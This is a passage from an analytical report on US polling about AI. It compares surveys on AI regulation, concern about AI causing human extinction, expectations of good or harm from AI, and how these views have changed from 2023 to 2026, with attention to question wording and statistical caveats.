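The combined 75% is not directly comparable with the 70% in 2023, because the questions differed. YouGov asked whether there should be more regulation than there is now, and named no agency. Someone who wanted stricter privacy rules enforced by a state could count towards the 75%. A voter satisfied with an existing regulator would not be counted, though that voter would have answered yes to Elsey and Moss.

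Polls that repeat a question give better evidence of change. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount. In February and March 2026, 65% said "too little" (*AI Topline*, 2026), and in June and July 68% did (*AI W38 Topline*, 2026). Both changes are upward, but each is small enough that chance could account for much of it.

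In Annenberg's summer poll, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done "too little". The question did not mention the FDA, so dislike of the FDA model can't explain the 22-point gap. But respondents were judging the government's actions at a time when a Republican president was resisting calls to slow AI down, so some Republicans may have been defending their own side and some Democrats criticising the other.

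Annenberg also asked who should take the lead on regulating AI. In February and March 2026, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

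## Extinction, everyday worry and expected harm

In both of YouGov's April 2023 polls, 46% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the second poll, 44% thought this outcome was at least somewhat likely.

The title of 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) suggests that even people who worked on such risks found the figures high. The nonprofit, which gives career advice on global problems, wondered whether people who discuss extinction from AI could now worry less about sounding like "sci fi" if they took the 46% at face value.

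### What "concerned" and "likely" can mean

Elsey and Moss cautioned that "concerned" could refer to how probable respondents thought extinction was, how bad they thought it would be, how anxious they felt about it, or some mixture. They also noted that the likelihood question had no time limit, so respondents may have had the very distant future in mind.

Other answers in the second poll support both criticisms. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned. When it then named causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity and 53% about a pandemic doing so. Anyone concerned about one of these should also be concerned about extinction in general, so the general figure ought to be the highest. According to YouGov, naming a possible cause makes people more likely to say they are concerned. In another YouGov survey, 41% were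 concerned that some technology would end the human race, less than the 46% for AI alone.

The missing time limit seems to matter even more. Only 18% of YouGov's respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that humanity would end, from any cause, within the next decade, compared with 51% for the next thousand years. So most of the 44% who thought extinction from AI likely were probably not thinking of the next ten years.

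### Separate questions about likelihood and worry

Elsey and Moss asked about likelihood and worry separately, and specified time frames in the likelihood questions. They estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The most common answer was "Not at all likely".

The answer options may explain part of the difference from YouGov's results. Elsey and Moss offered "slightly likely" as a step below "moderately likely", and some people who would have told YouGov "somewhat likely" may have chosen "slightly likely" here.

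Far more people, an estimated 67%, thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass human intelligence eventually, and only 15% thought this was not at all likely. Many respondents must therefore have expected AI to become more intelligent than people without expecting it to wipe them out in the next 50 years.

Younger people in Elsey and Moss's survey were more likely to expect extinction, but the oldest respondents were the most supportive of a pause. YouGov found a similar age gap in concern about extinction, which 60% of adults under 30 reported, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over.

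Elsey and Moss asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, 21% worried a fair amount and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. They concluded that a headline about widespread concern over the end of humanity can suggest an "active emotional engagement" that most people do not feel.

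They also acknowledged that they had no comparable figure for any other issue. People may worry just as little about nuclear war from day to day. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a more recent poll that does compare AI with other issues. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" overstates this result, since someone can fear AI and still rank two other issues above it. But the poll does show that people can expect a catastrophe without making it a political priority.

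### Choosing the most likely cause

Elsey and Moss also asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic (8%). AI came last of the five named causes, with 4%. Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats (6% against 3%), while Democrats were far more likely to choose climate change.

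A question that allows one choice can hide a widely held second place, as a reply under the version of the report that Rethink Priorities posted on the Effective Altruism Forum points out. Suppose that people rank three threats like this:

| Invented example | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% of people | Nuclear war | AI | Climate change |
| 48% of people | Climate change | AI | Nuclear war |
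| 4% of people | AI | Nuclear war | Climate change |

AI comes last as the most likely cause of extinction, with 4% of first choices. But everyone ranks it first or second, with 52% ranking it above nuclear war and 52% ranking it above climate change. AI would come first in a series of two-way comparisons.

In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change with 34%, a pandemic with 26%, an asteroid with 22% and AI with 16%. AI still ranked fifth, though its share was larger than in Elsey and Moss's survey because respondents could choose three causes. About 17% had picked AI when YouGov asked in 2023, so its low share probably isn't new.

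AI also ranked fifth of nine possible causes of human extinction when YouGov asked people in April 2023 how concerned they were about each. It ranked lower on likelihood, ahead of only a global inability to have children and an alien invasion. A quarter of respondents thought an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, which is a reason to be cautious about the 44% who said the same of AI.

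### Guessing what other people think

People might hide a belief in extinction from AI for fear of seeming unhinged, or profess one for fear of seeming naive. Misreporting a view to avoid looking bad is called social desirability bias. To check for it, Elsey and Moss asked respondents to estimate what share of the US population considered extinction from AI at least moderately likely. People who would not admit to a view themselves may still answer honestly about how common it is.

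Most people (64%) guessed between 0% and 20%. Respondents chose from ranges, so Elsey and Moss estimated the exact guesses by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For example, one beta distribution puts the share of guesses below x at 1 − (1 − x)^4.5. It has a mean of 18% and a median of 14%, with 63% of guesses below 20%. Elsey and Moss's estimates for the next ten years were very close to this, with a mean of 18% and a median of 13%.

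Both figures are higher than the 9% who expressed the belief themselves. The gap may mean that some people concealed it, but Elsey and Moss could not rule out that people overestimate how many others expect extinction, or that they guess poorly because the question is so unfamiliar.

Random error alone could produce much of the gap in the means. If the true share is 9%, a guess can be at most 9 points too low but up to 91 points too high, so careless answers pull the mean upwards. The median is less sensitive to this and is only 4 points above the direct estimate. Elsey and Moss suggested that future surveys also measure how prone each respondent is to social desirability bias. If concealment causes the gap, the gap should be larger among people more prone to that bias.

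### More good than harm?

The survey's largest conflict with an earlier poll was over whether AI would do more good or more harm. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected more good and 31% expected more harm, while the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) had found 9% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm. The table adds two later YouGov polls that asked similar questions.

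| Date | Question | More good | Balanced | More harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (Monmouth) | Good or harm to society | 9% | 46% | 41% |
| April 2023 (Elsey and Moss) | Good or harm | 48% | 19% | 31% |
| August 2025 (YouGov) | Benefits or drawbacks for society | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| March–April 2026 (YouGov) | Positive or negative effects on society | 31% | 17% | 46% |

Elsey and Moss said it was unclear why their results conflicted with Monmouth's. They noted that Monmouth's poll was earlier and had only 805 respondents. They also noted that it described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which might bring hostile machines to mind. Their own survey also offered more degrees of good and harm to choose from than Monmouth's did.

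Sample size cannot explain a 39-point difference, because the margin of error for 805 people is about 3.5 points before weighting. Timing is also a weak explanation. The Monmouth University Polling Institute reports that its results had barely changed since 2015, and that 39% expected more harm when another pollster asked the same question in 1987.

The extra answer options probably mattered more, since someone who leaned slightly towards good could have chosen "equal" in Monmouth's poll and "more good" in Elsey and Moss's. But the balanced group was only 27 points smaller in their survey, so even if all 27 points had moved to "more good", that share would have reached only 36%, 12 points short of 48%.

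Monmouth's description of AI could account for some of the rest, although nobody has tested this by randomly assigning people to hear it or not. Another likely cause is who responded. When the Sentience Institute compared Prolific's members with other Americans in 2024, the members were more familiar with AI and saw less risk in it. YouGov (2025) found that 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, close to Elsey and Moss's 48% and 31%. Among all of YouGov's respondents, 26% expected a positive effect and 47% a negative one.

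Opinion has also become more negative since 2023, so the later polls make the conflict look larger than it is. YouGov found that the share expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. But many people were already pessimistic in 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life at 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, when only 10% felt more excited than concerned. Elsey and Moss's 48% is therefore probably too high an estimate for the whole population.

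### Which attitudes go together

Elsey and Moss used regressions to see how these attitudes relate to each other and to policy views. Each regression predicted one answer, such as support for a pause, from people's other answers about AI, while controlling for age, race, sex, region, education, income and party. It treated each attitude as a ranked scale, where each step up could change the prediction by any amount but always in the same direction. To isolate one attitude, they varied it and held the others at their median.

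Support for a pause was higher among people who expected more harm from AI, worried more about it or thought extinction within 50 years was more likely. Those who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, and also more likely to oppose an FDA-like agency for AI. People who worried more or thought extinction more likely tended to be more supportive of the agency, but these associations were not robust.

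Worry about AI was most strongly associated with expecting it to do more harm than good. Belief in extinction from AI was a weaker predictor, and belief in superhuman AI was weaker still. Elsey and Moss suggested that people find it easier to imagine losing a job than the end of humanity, and may worry more about problems they can do something about. They also offered the simpler explanation that the good-or-harm question captures every kind of concern about AI.

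Later results fit the catch-all explanation. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, people who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with a statement that put present ethical problems ahead of speculative harms. Much of the public seems to have a single, general level of unease about AI, even though activists often treat these two positions as rivals. If this unease is general, the regressions can't show that fear of extinction in particular makes people want a pause.

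### A statement on extinction

In June 2023, Rethink Priorities surveyed another 2,407 adults through Prolific about a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signatories, who included prominent AI researchers and executives, wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. An estimated 59% of adults agreed and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it.

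This majority is compatible with the 4% who had picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction, because people can think a danger deserves attention without thinking it the greatest one. Agreeing with the statement also requires no sacrifice, and Rethink Priorities warned that people who endorse it may not support specific policies to put it into effect.

The survey also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean answer was 26% and the median was 15%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people gave exactly zero. A minority of very high answers pulls up the mean. Some of these may come from people who write 50% to mean they have no idea.

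Each of these summaries would lead to a different headline, and Rethink Priorities recommended reporting the whole distribution. It also cautioned that people who answer with a probability may not understand what that number implies.

AI Impacts went further and called such results "striking but misleading". It pointed to another survey with a median of 1% instead of 15%, and argued that people's true estimates, if they have any, must be well below 15% because they see several other risks as bigger. If someone gives AI a 15% chance of ending humanity and thinks four other threats are each more likely to do so, the five chances add up to more than 75%, and few people seem to think extinction is that likely.

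The argument assumes that people's probabilities are consistent, but YouGov's respondents were more concerned about particular causes of extinction than about extinction in general. So a median of 15% may reflect sincere answers that conflict with the same people's other answers. In that case, it is a poor guide to what they would do about the risk, and they may have no "true" estimate.

### Why some people disagreed

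Rethink Priorities followed up in August 2023 by asking a new group of Prolific members to explain their answers about the CAIS statement on AI. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count towards more than one.

The most common objection, in 36% of comments, was that other problems mattered more. In 23%, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction, and in 22% they argued that it was not a threat yet. One person wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". About 9% of comments expressed confidence that humans would stay in control, and the same share mentioned AI's benefits.

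Many of those who disagreed were objecting to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, and some said they wanted careful monitoring of AI, so it would be a mistake to count all 26% who disagreed in June as unworried.

Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43% compared with 28%), often climate change. Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and wanted a larger study to confirm it. The sample was unweighted, and the reasons people gave may be justifications they thought of afterwards.

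### Changes since 2023

Concern about extinction was almost the same in 2026 as in 2023, and lower in between, even though people who disagreed in 2023 because AI was not yet a threat might have changed their minds as the technology improved. Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the figure for late 2024, and the others come directly from YouGov.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
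|---|---|
| April 2023 (both polls) | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The recent polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for a difference between two of them is about 5 points. The fall to 36% and the later recovery are therefore probably real, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be chance. None of these polls shows why concern dipped. In 2026, YouGov asked about extinction after a list of other possible harms, from deepfakes to weapons, and this order may also have raised concern.

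Everyday worry rose in the two years after the survey, though most people still did not worry much. Rethink Priorities repeated its worry question in Pulse, a large recurring survey of US adults. The share worrying only a little or not at all fell from 72% in April 2023 to 68% that June, 60% in summer 2024 and 56% in early 2025, when Pulse had about 5,600 respondents.

Rethink Priorities summarised the change in worry between April 2023 and early 2025 using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the later survey worries more than one from the earlier survey, with ties counting as half. The result was 59%, where 50% would mean no overall difference.

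The published percentages imply that the later person worries more in about 45% of random pairs, the earlier person worries more in 26%, and both give the same answer in 29%. Rethink Priorities describes the result as 59% of adults being expected to report more worry than they would have in 2023, which isn't quite accurate. Pulse also compares different people, so it cannot show how many individuals changed their minds.

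The measure was only 51% between summer 2024 and early 2025, and Rethink Priorities thought worry might be levelling off. It planned to check this in a third wave later in 2025, but no results from that wave appear to be public.

### What Elsey and Moss concluded for policy

Based on their April 2023 results, Elsey and Moss expected the public to be broadly receptive to well-designed regulation and to efforts to stop companies racing each other. They thought stances that were more extreme relative to the public's level of concern might have "little mass appeal", particularly because people expected AI to do substantial good. They added that they were describing public opinion rather than saying what it should be, and that events or persuasion could change it.

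Rethink Priorities' questions support the first expectation more directly than the second. The survey did not ask about any policy stricter than a pause, and Rethink Priorities inferred the lack of appetite for extreme stances from low worry and from the 48% of respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm. Worry has risen since, and other pollsters have not found as much optimism among the general public.

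They also did not say what would count as extreme. If a ban counts, later polls give mixed evidence about support for one. Few likely voters preferred an outright ban on AI to mandatory standards in 2026. Most supported the Sanders–Casar bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, but that question offered no milder alternative.
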